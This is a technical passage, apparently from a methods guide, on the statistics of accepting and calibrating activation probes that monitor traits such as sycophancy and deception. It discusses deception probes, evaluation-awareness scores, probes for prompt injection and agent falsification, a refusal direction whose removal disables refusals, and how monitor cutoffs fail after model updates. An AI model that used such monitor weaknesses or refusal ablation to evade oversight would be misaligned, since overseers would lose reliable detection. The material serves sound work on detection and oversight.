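| Margin over the strongest control concept | A response to sycophancy at least 1.2 higher than to friendliness | It targets the confusions the researcher has reason to expect | The list of controls and how strongly the test texts express them |
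| Requirement from the intended use | Catch 80 of 100 sycophantic replies by flagging 200 in all | Missing it has a known cost | The assumed costs and the assumed frequency of the trait |

### A fixed gap

Imagine a laboratory that accepts any probe at least 0.10 more accurate on the trait than on a control. One probe reaches 0.90 on the trait and 0.80 on the control, with 100 independent examples for each. The gap is exactly 0.10, and its standard error is

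√(0.9 × 0.1/100 + 0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.05

so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.00 to 0.20. The estimate meets the rule, but the data don't show that the true gap does. A probe with a true gap of only 0.05 would reach 0.10 about one time in six.

To show that the gap is at least 0.10, the lower end of the interval has to reach 0.10. If the estimate stays at 0.10, no sample is large enough to achieve this. If the control accuracy were 0.75 instead, about 430 examples of each kind would be enough. The formula above assumes independence, but when both accuracies come from the same replies, their errors may be correlated. In that case, the researcher should resample the replies and recompute the gap each time.

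The number 0.10 is also hard to defend. Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property, but what counts as high depends on the scale. If scores are normally distributed, raising the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.60 takes an increase in d of 0.36, while raising it from 0.89 to 0.99 takes an increase of 1.56.

*Cosine Misleads* (2026) reports such gaps for probes that read the letter of a multiple-choice answer from five variants of a vision-language model. At one token position, selectivity against random letters was above 25 percentage points in every variant, which the paper takes as evidence that the answer is decodable there. At another position, it was below 10 points in every variant, which the paper takes as consistent with no information about the answer. The first reading is easy to accept because the gap is so large. But a gap of 8 points isn't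 zero, and it is unclear how the paper would have interpreted a gap of 15 points.

A threshold fixed in advance at least stops people from changing the standard to suit the result. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* tests, in one part, whether directions from one model work in another, using cutoffs chosen before the experiments. A direction that keeps at least 80 percent of its effect counts as strongly shared, and one that keeps under 50 percent counts as weakly shared. The experimenters admit that these are round numbers and also report the ratios, which was wise because nine of the twelve model pairs were inconclusive.

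### A permutation null

To build a permutation null, the researcher shuffles the trait labels, repeats the whole procedure and records the test score. After B shuffles,

p = (1 + k)/(B + 1)

where k is the number of shuffled results at least as good as the real one. If 12 of 999 shuffles do as well, p = 13/1,000 = 0.013. The added 1 counts the real labelling as one of the possible labellings, so p can't be zero. If the labels had nothing to do with the activations, the real result would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1, so a p of 0.05 or less would occur at most 5 percent of the time.

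Each shuffle has to include refitting the probe. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, compared this with the common shortcut of keeping the fitted probe and resampling only the test examples. In simulations with no real effect and a nominal error rate of 5 percent, the shortcut gave false positives up to 9 percent of the time, compared with 2 to 2.5 percent for refitting. The shortcut misses the variation that comes from fitting. To make refitting fast, Braun used ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a penalty on large weights. Its predictions are a fixed matrix times the labels, so each new shuffle takes one matrix multiplication.

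The shuffle should break only the link between label and activation. If some questions draw more sycophantic replies than others, this means shuffling labels within each question. If the data come in matched pairs, it means swapping the two labels within randomly chosen pairs.

When opposed system prompts determine the labels, the independent units are the prompts, not the replies, because all replies under one prompt share its side effects. Swapping labels within five pairs of prompts gives only 2⁵ = 32 labellings, including the real one. Reversing all the labels reverses the probe and leaves the AUROC unchanged, so at least two of the 32 results equal the real one, and p can't be lower than 2/32 = 0.06. Five pairs therefore can't reach 0.05 in this strict test, however many replies there are. Six pairs could, since 2/64 = 0.03.

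### Searching over layers and tokens

Few researchers test only one probe. Trying 32 layers at each of 5 token positions makes 160 candidates, and if none of them can read the trait, about 8 would still have p ≤ 0.05 by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so each probe must reach p ≤ 0.05/160 = 0.0003125. Since the smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1), where B is the number of permutations, this takes at least 3,199 permutations, and more if any shuffled result scores as high as the real one. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) applies the same correction to 120 permutation tests at a stricter overall level of 0.01, which would take at least 11,999 permutations per test if p is calculated the same way.

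It is better to make the search part of the procedure that each permutation repeats. The researcher shuffles the labels once, fits all 160 candidates to them, and keeps only the best score. The real best score then competes against the shuffled best scores. A small invented example with three layers shows the difference:

| Labels (invented AUROCs) | Layer 10 | Layer 15 | Layer 20 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
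| Real | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Shuffle 1 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Shuffle 2 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Shuffle 3 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

At layer 15 alone, no shuffle reaches 0.68, so p takes its lowest possible value of 1/4. But the researcher chose layer 15 because it scored best, so they should compare its score with the best score from each shuffle. The best layer in the second shuffle scored 0.69, which gives p = 2/4. Comparing best scores is a single test however many candidates there are, so it needs no further correction. A p of 0.05 requires at least 19 permutations, and several hundred give a much more stable answer.

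The test on maxima also adjusts for the similarity between candidates, which the Bonferroni correction does not. With 50 positive and 50 negative test replies, the AUROC on shuffled labels has a standard deviation of about 0.058. One useless probe exceeds 0.60 about 5 percent of the time. The best of 160 independent useless probes typically reaches 0.65 and exceeds 0.70 about 5 percent of the time. But neighbouring layers give similar scores, so a real search behaves as if it had fewer candidates. If 160 candidates behave like 20 independent ones, the 5 percent limit falls to 0.66. A probe with an AUROC of 0.68 would then pass the test on maxima but fail under Bonferroni. The test on maxima works only if each shuffle is the same for every layer and token. If some candidates have much noisier scores than others, the researcher should first subtract each candidate's shuffled average from its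 score and divide the result by its shuffled standard deviation. Otherwise the noisiest candidates will dominate the maximum.

In *One Mistake, Three Layers*, Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) measured how often a search across layers goes wrong when each layer has its own threshold. They studied a model that predicts the structure of proteins together with the molecules that bind to them. It isn't a language model, but its layers also each add to a running representation. At each of 48 layers, they used a linear probe to identify the parts of a protein that line a binding pocket. They shuffled the labels within each protein 100 times, used the same shuffles at every layer, and set each layer's threshold at the fifth highest of its 100 scores on shuffled labels.

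At most 5 percent of shuffled results cross the threshold set for their layer, but in about seven shuffles out of ten, at least one of the 48 layers crossed its threshold. Requiring three adjacent layers to cross reduced this to between 12 and 17 percent of shuffles, and requiring five reduced it to between 4 and 7 percent. Adjacent layers share most of their noise, so when one crosses by chance, its neighbours usually do too, which makes the three-layer rule less strict than it sounds. The five-layer rule suits the researchers' question of the depth at which the information first appears, but the maximum across layers is simpler for accepting or rejecting a probe.

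Noël found that published scores for evaluation awareness look quite different after an adjustment of this kind. Each score is the largest distance of the AUROC from 0.5 at any layer. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the published score was 0.211. Noël kept the method but swapped labels within random pairs of prompts. The resulting meaningless directions scored 0.148 on average with one prompt format and 0.206 with another. The published code contains both formats, with no record of which one produced the 0.211, so that score could be either 2.07 or 0.18 standard deviations above the chance level. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score of 0.190 was below the chance level in both formats.

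The adjustment doesn't always overturn a result. In another published study, the correlation between scores and model size was 0.600, and it fell only to 0.561 after subtracting what the search over layers would produce by chance.

### Why beating chance is a weak standard

A permutation test can show that a probe performs better than chance, but the p-value depends on the amount of data as well as the quality of the probe. With 1,000 replies in each class, an AUROC of 0.55 is nearly four standard errors above chance, but a probe with that AUROC is too weak to be used for classifying replies.

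In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, Zhao (2025) wrote and rated 636 short sentences on a seven-step scale, from "collapse" (despair and self-blame) to "unity" (compassion and peace), and trained probes on four sentence-embedding models and on the final token of one chat model at layer 24. With 200 shuffles, all five models had the same p-value, 1/201 = 0.00498, because no shuffled result matched a real one. Yet their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, ranged from 0.568 for the chat model to 0.715 for the best embedding model. More shuffles would have lowered the p-values but would not have helped to show which probes were good enough. Layer 24 was also chosen in an earlier comparison of layers that was not repeated for the shuffled data. This is unlikely to change the verdict when results are so far from chance, but it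 would matter for a borderline probe.

Even an untrained network can pass a comparison with shuffled scores, because its activations carry some information about the input even when the weights are random. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026), an untrained vision model beat all of its shuffled scores, so the study also marks which trained models beat the untrained one by more than two standard errors. A copy of the language model with random weights gives the same comparison for a trait probe.

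Chance can be too low a standard when the two classes of text differ in wording. Noël trained a classifier only on which words occur in the prompts that researchers use to score evaluation-awareness probes. It separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with an average of 0.515 on shuffled labels. Almost any direction related to wording or format could do well on such data.

In the protein study, the real probes scored above their thresholds at all 48 layers in all four groups of proteins. The weakest group's best score was 0.270 and the strongest group's was 0.609, while the thresholds were all below 0.10. Because every group passed, the researchers reported that their main test could not distinguish between the groups.

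### A margin over the strongest control concept

A more demanding rule is that the probe's response to the trait must exceed its response to every control by some margin. Measured in standard deviations of the score, the margin has a concrete meaning. Let the trait raise the score by d and friendliness raise it by c, and assume that the two effects add up. The hardest task for the probe is to rank a cold sycophantic reply, which scores d on average, above a friendly honest one, which scores c. With bell curves of equal spread, the AUROC for this comparison is

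Φ((d − c)/√2)

A margin of 1.2 therefore corresponds to an AUROC of 0.80 in the hardest comparison. The sycophancy probe from the invented case has d = 0.2 and c = 2.8, so its margin is −2.6 and its AUROC is 0.03. It would rank nearly every friendly honest reply above nearly every cold sycophantic one.

This justifies the margin better than choosing a round number would, but the margin still depends on the choice of texts. Mildly friendly test replies produce a smaller c than effusive ones. The effects of the controls can also add up. If friendliness, length and good news each raise the score by 0.6, the largest effect of any single control is 0.6, but a long, friendly reply with good news gains 1.8. The researcher should test some texts that combine controls likely to occur together.

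Braun's work shows how a probe's margin over a control can mislead for purely statistical reasons. It tries to detect whether a benchmark's questions were in a model's training data, using a probe that separates them from questions that were not. Since the two sets may also differ in wording, the natural measure is the probe's margin in accuracy over a classifier that uses only surface features of the text, such as character sequences and length. In simulations where neither set was in the training data, a test on the best layer's margin gave false positives 3 percent of the time with 96 surface features, but 99 percent of the time with 1,200. With so many features and so little data, the classifier learned poorly and its accuracy fell from 0.652 to 0.570, so the probe's margin grew although the activations had not changed.

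Braun's solution was to compare layers with one another, using layer weights aₗ that add up to zero. The classifier's accuracy C is the same at every layer, so it cancels out:

Σ aₗ(Aₗ − C) = Σ aₗAₗ

where Aₗ is the probe's accuracy at layer ℓ. Surface differences can themselves become easier or harder to read with depth, so Braun also subtracted the pattern for a placebo, which was a comparison between two halves of the unseen set with different wording. In one set of simulations, this second step lowered the false-positive rate from 0.717 to 0.050.

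In real models, the placebo estimate was noisy, with a standard deviation 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the permutation null. When Braun included this uncertainty, the p-value of one apparently significant result rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745. The contrast between layers doesn't suit a probe that reads one layer, but the two failures matter for any margin. A weak control makes a probe look selective, and a margin has to include both the probe's uncertainty and the control's.

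### A requirement from the intended use

The best reason for a threshold is that the probe would be useless below it. An AUROC that many people would accept may not be enough. *VERS* (2026), on steering models that reason step by step, includes a probe with an AUROC of 0.84 that predicts whether a useful episode of doubt is about to begin. Only about 0.5 percent of the candidate points in the reasoning come before such an episode, and the steering switches on at the 10 percent with the highest scores. Even if the probe caught every useful episode, only about one in 20 of the points where steering switches on would come before one.

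Basing the standard on the probe's intended use avoids this problem. Suppose a company's model writes 10,000 replies a day, of which 100 are sycophantic. Reviewers can read 200 replies and want to see at least 80 of the sycophantic ones. The probe can therefore flag at most 120 of the 9,900 other replies, or 1.2 percent. If the probe's scores for the two groups follow normal distributions with equal spread, catching 80 percent of the sycophantic replies at that rate requires the group means to be 3.1 standard deviations apart (d = 3.1), which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.986.

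The same company may also want to know whether a new model is more sycophantic on average. If the share of sycophantic replies has risen from 10 to 20 percent and the probe's d is 1.5, the mean score rises by 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15. With 1,000 replies from each model, that is about three standard errors, so the probe's AUROC of 0.86 is enough. But in this comparison, a small response to a control can cause a large error. If the share of friendly replies has also risen, from 30 to 50 percent, a response of 0.75 to friendliness would raise the mean by another 0.15. To keep this false increase to a third of the real one, the response to friendliness must be at most 0.25.

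No single AUROC makes a trait probe good enough for every use. Deriving the standard from the use replaces an arbitrary threshold with assumptions about how harmful each kind of error is, how often the trait occurs and how the probe's scores are distributed. Those assumptions can be just as uncertain, but other people can check them and redo the calculation when the use changes.

### Combining the tests

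For most trait probes, a sensible standard combines a requirement on the trait with a limit on every control. The researcher accepts the probe if

- the lower 95 percent confidence bound on its AUROC for the trait is at least the required value, and
- the upper 95 percent confidence bound on the size of its response to each control is at most the limit.

The bounds put the burden of proof on the probe. A control response that isn't significantly different from zero may simply come from too few texts. The table applies the requirements for comparing two models to an invented probe:

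| Test (invented) | Estimate | Bound | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for sycophancy, 200 replies per class | 0.92 | At least 0.90 | At least 0.85 | Pass |
| Response to friendliness, 400 texts per side | 0.10 | At most 0.22 | At most 0.25 | Pass |
| Response to length, 50 texts per side | 0.05 | At most 0.38 | At most 0.25 | Not shown |

The estimated response to length is the smaller of the two, but with only 50 texts per side, the true response could easily be above the limit. The researcher can't accept the probe yet and needs to write more pairs of long and short texts. Because a response may also be negative, the lower end of the interval must also stay above −0.25.

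If a probe must pass every test to be accepted, the tests need no correction for multiple testing. A probe whose true response to friendliness exceeds the limit has at most a 5 percent chance of passing the friendliness test, and adding nine more tests can't raise its chance of being accepted. But good probes fail more often as tests are added. If a good probe passes each of ten independent tests 90 percent of the time, it passes all ten only 35 percent of the time. A longer list of controls therefore requires more texts per control.

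The bounds should reflect every source of variation that matters in use, including the wording of the system prompts. Suppose a probe has AUROCs of 0.93, 0.91, 0.90, 0.88 and 0.78 on five held-out pairs of prompts, with a mean of 0.88. Treating 400 test replies as independent gives a lower bound of 0.85, while treating the five pairs as a sample of possible prompts gives 0.82. For a probe that will be used with new prompts, 0.82 is the right figure, and more replies to the same prompts would hardly raise it.

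### Choosing the best candidate

Choosing among candidates requires a correction, because testing more inadequate probes makes it more likely that at least one will pass by chance. If 160 inadequate candidates each have an independent 5 percent chance of meeting the standard, at least one will almost certainly meet it.

The best candidate's estimate is also too high on average, an effect called the winner's curse. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated this effect using ordinary 90 percent confidence intervals for the highest-scoring candidate. When the candidates did not really differ, the interval contained the winner's true value less than 1 percent of the time. This rose to 78 percent with a moderate difference and 89 percent with a large one. The problem is worst when the candidates are hard to tell apart, as neighbouring layers often are.

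Bonferroni intervals help on average, but a researcher who relies on them is most likely to be overconfident after choosing the wrong probe. In another of their simulations, one candidate was truly better than the rest. Bonferroni intervals with a nominal level of 90 percent contained the selected candidate's true value 98 percent of the time overall, but only 81 percent of the time when chance had picked a wrong one.

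Fresh data avoids both problems. If the researcher applies the joint rule only to the chosen probe, on a test set that played no part in the choice, ordinary bounds are valid without correction. This can also be much less conservative. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) compares the two approaches for rules that decide which answers to maths problems to accept. With Bonferroni, the calibrated rules accepted no answers. A rule chosen on development data and calibrated on separate data accepted about a fifth of the answers, of which 93 percent were correct.

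An early example of choosing both layer and token by explicit cutoffs comes from work on refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found in each of 13 chat models a direction whose removal stops the model from refusing harmful requests. For every layer and several token positions, they computed the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless prompts. They then picked the direction whose removal left the least refusal on harmful validation prompts, provided that it met three conditions:

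- Adding the direction to harmless prompts makes the model refuse (an "induce score" above 0).
- Removing it barely changes the model's predictions on harmless prompts (a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two sets of probabilities, below 0.1).
- The layer is in the first 80 percent of the model, to stay away from the final layers that turn activations into words.

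Like the joint rule, this rule optimises one quantity and limits the side effects. Its conditions are explicit, so anyone can repeat the choice. The first condition is included because a refusal direction should produce refusals. The figures 0.1 and 80 percent are conventions. The chosen directions of some models came close to the 0.1 limit, so a stricter one would have led to different choices for those models. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the same three cutoffs for compressed models.

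All these conditions concern steering. A rule for a trait probe would use readings instead. For example, it could select the probe with the highest AUROC on validation data among candidates whose response to every control is below 0.25. The chosen probe would still have to pass the joint rule on fresh data, because it may have met the 0.25 limit by luck.

### Varying the threshold

Any standard is partly a judgement, so a report should show whether its conclusion would hold under other reasonable choices. Printing the bounds lets readers check much of this themselves. If the lower bound on AUROC is 0.90, they can see that the probe would meet any requirement up to 0.90, even if they disagree with the laboratory's requirement of 0.85.

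Rahimimovassagh and colleagues did this for the cutoff that separates binding pockets similar to those in the model's training data from new ones. They tried cutoffs of 50 and 100 as well as the original 80, on a 100-point similarity scale. New pockets in familiar protein families had the lowest probe scores at all three cutoffs, but their median score varied from 0.079 to 0.365, and the order of the other groups changed. They therefore reported that this group was the hardest regardless of the cutoff, but that the order of the others depended on it.

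*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* applies the same idea to a standard derived from use. Steering towards "unknown" replaced many wrong guesses with "I don't know", but it also replaced some correct answers. To limit the damage, the experimenters steered only on questions that a probe had flagged as unlikely to get a correct answer. They would accept this arrangement if it kept at least 80 percent of the benefit, measured on errors the model was unsure about, with at most half of the cost. The probe flagged a question if its score exceeded a chosen percentile of the scores for correctly answered questions, originally the 90th. The experimenters later recalculated the results for six percentiles, taken over a slightly larger set of those questions. Each cell gives the share of the benefit kept, then the share of the cost paid:

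| Percentile | LLaMA | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75th | 0.91, 0.63 | 0.95, 0.64 | 0.98, 1.00 |
| 80th | 0.86, 0.59 | 0.97, 0.57 | 0.98, 1.00 |
| 85th | 0.79, 0.54 | 0.92, 0.43 (pass) | 0.98, 0.80 |
| 90th | 0.70, 0.41 | 0.86, 0.36 (pass) | 0.98, 0.80 |
| 95th | 0.61, 0.22 | 0.81, 0.36 (pass) | 0.92, 0.80 |
| 97.5th | 0.54, 0.19 | 0.59, 0.29 | 0.87, 0.60 |

In LLaMA the probe fails at every percentile, because any threshold loose enough to keep 80 percent of the benefit of steering also causes more than half of the loss in correct answers. In Qwen it passes from the 85th to the 95th percentile, so its success doesn't depend on the original choice of the 90th. Gemma's failure is much weaker evidence, because steering on every question lost only five of its 644 correct answers, and one or two questions can therefore change the result.

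The same table shows how other acceptance rules would have changed the results. If the experimenters had required 90 percent of the benefit, Qwen would have passed only at the 85th percentile, where it lost six of a possible 14 correct answers. Losing two more would have made it fail there too. If they had required only 65 percent, LLaMA would have passed at the 90th percentile.

The experimenters also tried flagging questions without a probe, using the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer. In LLaMA, this method kept 90 percent of the benefit for 46 percent of the cost, which met the standard, while the probe failed at every setting. In Qwen, the method kept only 76 percent of the benefit and failed, while the probe passed.

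## Setting the cutoff on a probe's score

An accepted probe outputs only a numerical score, s. To get a yes-or-no reading, the researcher chooses a cutoff t and calls the trait present when s > t.

### Four ways to choose a cutoff

In the formulas below, TPR(t) is the detection rate, or the share of replies with the trait that score above t. FPR(t) is the false-positive rate, and π is the share of all replies that have the trait. The two costs are the cost of missing a reply with the trait and the cost of a false alarm.

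| Rule | Cutoff |
|---|---|
| Default probability of 0.5 | t = 0, because 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) > 0.5 exactly when s > 0 |
| Best balanced accuracy | The t that maximises ½[TPR(t) + 1 − FPR(t)] |
| Fixed false-positive rate α | The lowest t at which FPR(t) ≤ α on control data |
| Lowest expected cost | The t that minimises π·c(miss)·[1 − TPR(t)] + (1 − π)·c(alarm)·FPR(t) |

The default cutoff suits a logistic regression whose probabilities are accurate, if false positives and false negatives are equally bad. Those probabilities depend on how common the trait was in the training data, so they are usually wrong for ordinary traffic. For a difference-in-means probe, a score of zero has no special meaning unless the researcher chose b to give it one. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), which tests classifiers for malicious prompts, reports best cutoffs from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets.

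Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of trait-free replies that the probe correctly passes. If the scores of replies with and without the trait follow bell curves of equal spread, the cutoff that maximises balanced accuracy is halfway between the two means. This cutoff doesn't depend on how rare the trait is. If 1 percent of replies have the trait, maximising balanced accuracy counts one miss as heavily as 99 false alarms.

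Setting the cutoff at a fixed false-positive rate requires only examples without the trait, which are easy to collect, but it doesn't guarantee that the probe will catch many examples with the trait. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe for falsification by AI agents with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8 percent of the positive examples at a false-positive rate of 2 percent, but only 18.9 percent at a rate of 1 percent.

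The cost rule uses the most information. With accurate probabilities, it flags a reply when

p > c(alarm) / [c(alarm) + c(miss)]

so if a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the cutoff is a probability of 1/21, or about 0.05. The difficulty is to put numbers on the costs.

For an example, take the company from the previous section, whose model writes 10,000 replies a day, 100 of them sycophantic. Suppose that its probe has d = 3, that scores are measured in standard deviations above the trait-free mean, and that a miss again costs 20 times as much as a false alarm:

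| Rule (invented probe) | Cutoff | Detection rate | False alarms a day | Daily cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default, equal groups in training | 1.50 | 93.3% | 661 | 795 |
| Default, nine trait-free replies per sycophantic one in training | 2.23 | 77.9% | 127 | 569 |
| Best balanced accuracy | 1.50 | 93.3% | 661 | 795 |
| False-positive rate of 1 percent | 2.33 | 75.0% | 99 | 599 |
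| Lowest expected cost | 2.03 | 83.3% | 208 | 542 |

The probes in the two default rows are equally good and differ only in their mix of training examples. So a researcher who adds trait-free examples to improve a probe also moves its default cutoff, and may not notice. The fixed rate of 1 percent is reasonable here, but 2.1 percent, the rate at the cutoff whose errors do the least harm, would be a better target.

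### Taking the cutoff from control data

To set the false-positive rate at 1 percent, the researcher collects perhaps 1,000 trait-free replies held out from training. The researcher scores each reply at the readout token and uses the eleventh-highest score as the cutoff, which leaves ten scores, or 1 percent, above it.

The true false-positive rate may be higher, because another sample would have a different ten highest scores. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) uses a classical result about sorted samples. If the n controls are independent draws from the same population as future replies, the true false-positive rate with the cutoff at the r-th highest score follows a Beta(r, n − r + 1) distribution. For the eleventh-highest of 1,000 scores, the middle 95 percent of this distribution runs from about 0.55 to 1.8 percent.

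To be 95 percent confident that the false-positive rate is no more than 1 percent, the researcher has to use the fifth-highest score as the cutoff. With fewer than 59 controls, even using the highest score isn't enough for 95 percent confidence that the rate is at most 5 percent. One of Gao's experiments had only 23 independent controls, so the monitor had no valid cutoff and raised no alarms. Gao rightly doesn't count the resulting false-positive rate of zero as a success.

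The researcher then checks the cutoff on fresh controls. If the true false-positive rate is p, the chance that none of m independent controls exceeds the cutoff is (1 − p)ᵐ. The 95 percent upper bound is the p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m)

For example, if none of 299 fresh controls scores above the cutoff, the researcher can be 95 percent confident that the false-positive rate is at most 1 percent.

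Good cutoffs often fail this check. A cutoff with a true false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent has only a 22 percent chance of producing no false alarms among 299 controls. If the researcher allows one false alarm, the check needs 473 controls. The researcher has to fix the number of controls beforehand, because adding more until the result looks good would invalidate the bound.

The controls must also be independent, and the false-alarm rate must be set per reply or per conversation, depending on which one an alarm sends to review. If each trait-free reply has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm and the scores are independent, a conversation with 20 such replies has an 18 percent chance of at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰). If one alarm sends the whole conversation to a reviewer, each control should be a conversation, represented by its highest score.

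These precautions don't protect against a change in the population. Another of Gao's experiments tested whether a probe could predict that an agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. The probe read the last token before the agent responded. Gao set its cutoff on 100 controls to keep the false alarm rate at or below 10 percent, with 95 percent confidence. On the test data, the probe raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases, or 18.7 percent. If the controls and test cases came from the same population, that many false alarms would occur less than 0.2 percent of the time, so a difference between the two groups is probably the cause.

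### Why most alarms can be false

Even a cutoff with a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. The share of alarms that are correct is

π·TPR / [π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR]

Suppose 1 response in 1,000 has the trait, and the probe flags 90 percent of these at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Out of 100,000 responses, 100 have the trait, and the probe flags 90 of them. It also flags 1 percent of the other 99,900, which is 999. Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged responses, or about 8 percent, have the trait.

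A reviewer therefore reads about 12 flagged responses for each real case. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses the same calculation to plan how experts check AI-written solutions. For half of the alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.09 percent. Confirming that rate would take about 3,300 fresh controls with no false alarms among them.

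Rarity affects the probe's probabilities in the same way. If a probe trained on equal numbers of responses with and without the trait gives a probability of 90 percent, the odds are 9 to 1 when half of all responses have the trait. When only 1 response in 1,000 has it, the odds become 9 × 1/999, which is a probability of about 0.9 percent.

A high false-positive rate is acceptable if each false alarm does little harm. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found that their best probe detected only 43 percent of high-stakes conversations at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. They conclude that the probe couldn't be the only monitor where false alarms directly affect users. But they suggest that false-positive rates of 20 to 40 percent could be acceptable if an alarm only sends the conversation to a more expensive model to check.

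### Which controls to include

Ordinary chat is the right control data for predicting how many false alarms reviewers will see. But it contains few hard cases, such as friendly honest replies, so the probe can wrongly flag these very often without raising the overall false-alarm rate much.

Suppose 5 percent of trait-free replies are friendly, and the friendliness probe gives them an average score of 2.8 and the rest an average of 0. A cutoff of 3.65 flags the intended 1 percent of all trait-free replies, but 20 percent of the friendly ones. If the researcher had used only neutral replies as controls, the cutoff would have been 2.33, and the probe would have flagged 68 percent of the friendly replies.

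That probe should have been rejected, but a good one has a milder form of the same problem. If friendliness raises the score by 0.25, the most that the previous section's acceptance limit allows, a cutoff that flags 1 percent of neutral replies flags 1.9 percent of friendly ones. Raising the cutoff to 2.58 lowers the rate for friendly replies to 1 percent, but with d = 3 it also lowers detection from 75 to 66 percent.

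Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this gap for probes that detect harmful prompts. They set each cutoff to flag 1 percent of ordinary harmless prompts, then tested the probes on 250 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, taken from the XSTest benchmark. At layer 16 of Mistral-7B, the probe flagged 5.3 percent of them.

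The researcher should calculate a cutoff for ordinary chat and one for each hard control concept, then use the highest. Each group needs enough examples to estimate its own cutoff. A higher false-positive rate may be sensible for some hard controls if they are rare and the highest cutoff would miss too many real cases.

The controls must also be free of the trait. If 1 percent of replies in a sample of ordinary chat are sycophantic and nobody removes them, they will account for many of the highest scores. In the example with d = 3, this would raise the cutoff from 2.33 to 2.67 and lower detection from 75 to 63 percent. Having a judge check the replies near and above the proposed cutoff is usually enough.

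### A deception probe's cutoff

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to detect deception in Llama-3.3-70B. They set its cutoff to give a false-positive rate of 1 percent on ordinary chat from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and replies. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) write in *Did you lie?* that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe detected 96 percent of the deceptive replies in a role-playing test.

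When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found a discrepancy in how the published code set the cutoff. The probe scores a reply by averaging over its tokens, so the cutoff should be the 99th percentile of the replies' averages. The code instead pooled the tokens from all replies and took the 99th percentile of their individual scores. With the cutoff corrected, the detection rate fell from 96 to 73.2 percent.

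The pooled cutoff was too lenient, which is surprising because single tokens vary more than averages and would be expected to make it too strict. A possible reason is that pooling gives long replies more weight. Short replies with unusually high averages would then have little effect on the pooled percentile, although each counts as a full false alarm when the probe scores whole replies.

A probe that reads only one token per reply avoids this mistake. But Cooney and colleagues note that the original researchers described the choice of cutoff as highly unstable, with small changes, such as using a different layer, greatly altering the detection rate.

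A strict cutoff can also make a probe appear to have lost all its signal. Cooney and colleagues trained probes of this type on models that had been fine-tuned to hide something, again setting cutoffs at a 1 percent false-positive rate on Alpaca. The median AUROC was 0.75, but the median balanced accuracy was only 0.52, close to the chance level of 0.5. If the scores for positives and negatives follow normal distributions with equal variance, a probe with an AUROC of 0.75 detects about 9 percent of positives at that false-positive rate, for a balanced accuracy of 0.54. The low median may therefore largely reflect the strict cutoff.

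### When the setting changes

A cutoff can fail in a new setting even if the probe ranks texts as well as before. If the trait-free scores there have mean μ and standard deviation σ, measured on the old scale, the false-positive rate becomes

1 − Φ((t − μ)/σ)

At t = 2.33, adding 1 to every score raises the rate from 1 to 9 percent. Multiplying every score by 1.5 instead raises it from 1 to 6 percent. Neither change affects AUROC.

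Moving to another token or layer can shift the scores in this way. So can changing the prompt, as Martorell and Bianchi did by adding questions, or even changing the style of the text. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that cutoffs chosen for balanced accuracy on one style of medical question did not carry over to others, even where AUROC did.

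*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tests how well a direction that detects compliance works when the topic changes. Across 20 domains, the direction's AUROC was 0.952 on the domain where it was fitted and 0.943 on the others. A cutoff set for a false-positive rate of 5 percent on one domain gave a median rate of 7 percent on the others, which many users could accept. But in the worst 5 percent of domain pairs, the rate was at least 26 percent, which an average over domains would not show.

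The problem also occurs outside language models. Angelakis (2026), in *REDE*, tested classifiers that separate tumours from healthy tissue by gene activity. On a new group of breast-cancer patients, some of the classifiers had AUROCs of 0.989 to 0.994 but, at their original cutoffs, classified every healthy sample as a tumour.

Once a probe is in use, the most likely change is an update to the model. Shire and Kim kept each probe and its cutoff fixed while replacing the model with a newer version. They made 18 such comparisons, using public models and averaging activations over prompts. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in one, although no AUROC changed by more than 0.0058.

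Replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with the chat version caused the largest increase in the false-positive rate, from 1.01 to 15.12 percent, while AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. After an update from one chat version to the next, the probe raised far fewer false alarms, but its detection rate fell from 73.8 to 36.5 percent. The drop in detection is more dangerous, because the users of a monitor are unlikely to complain about a lack of alarms.

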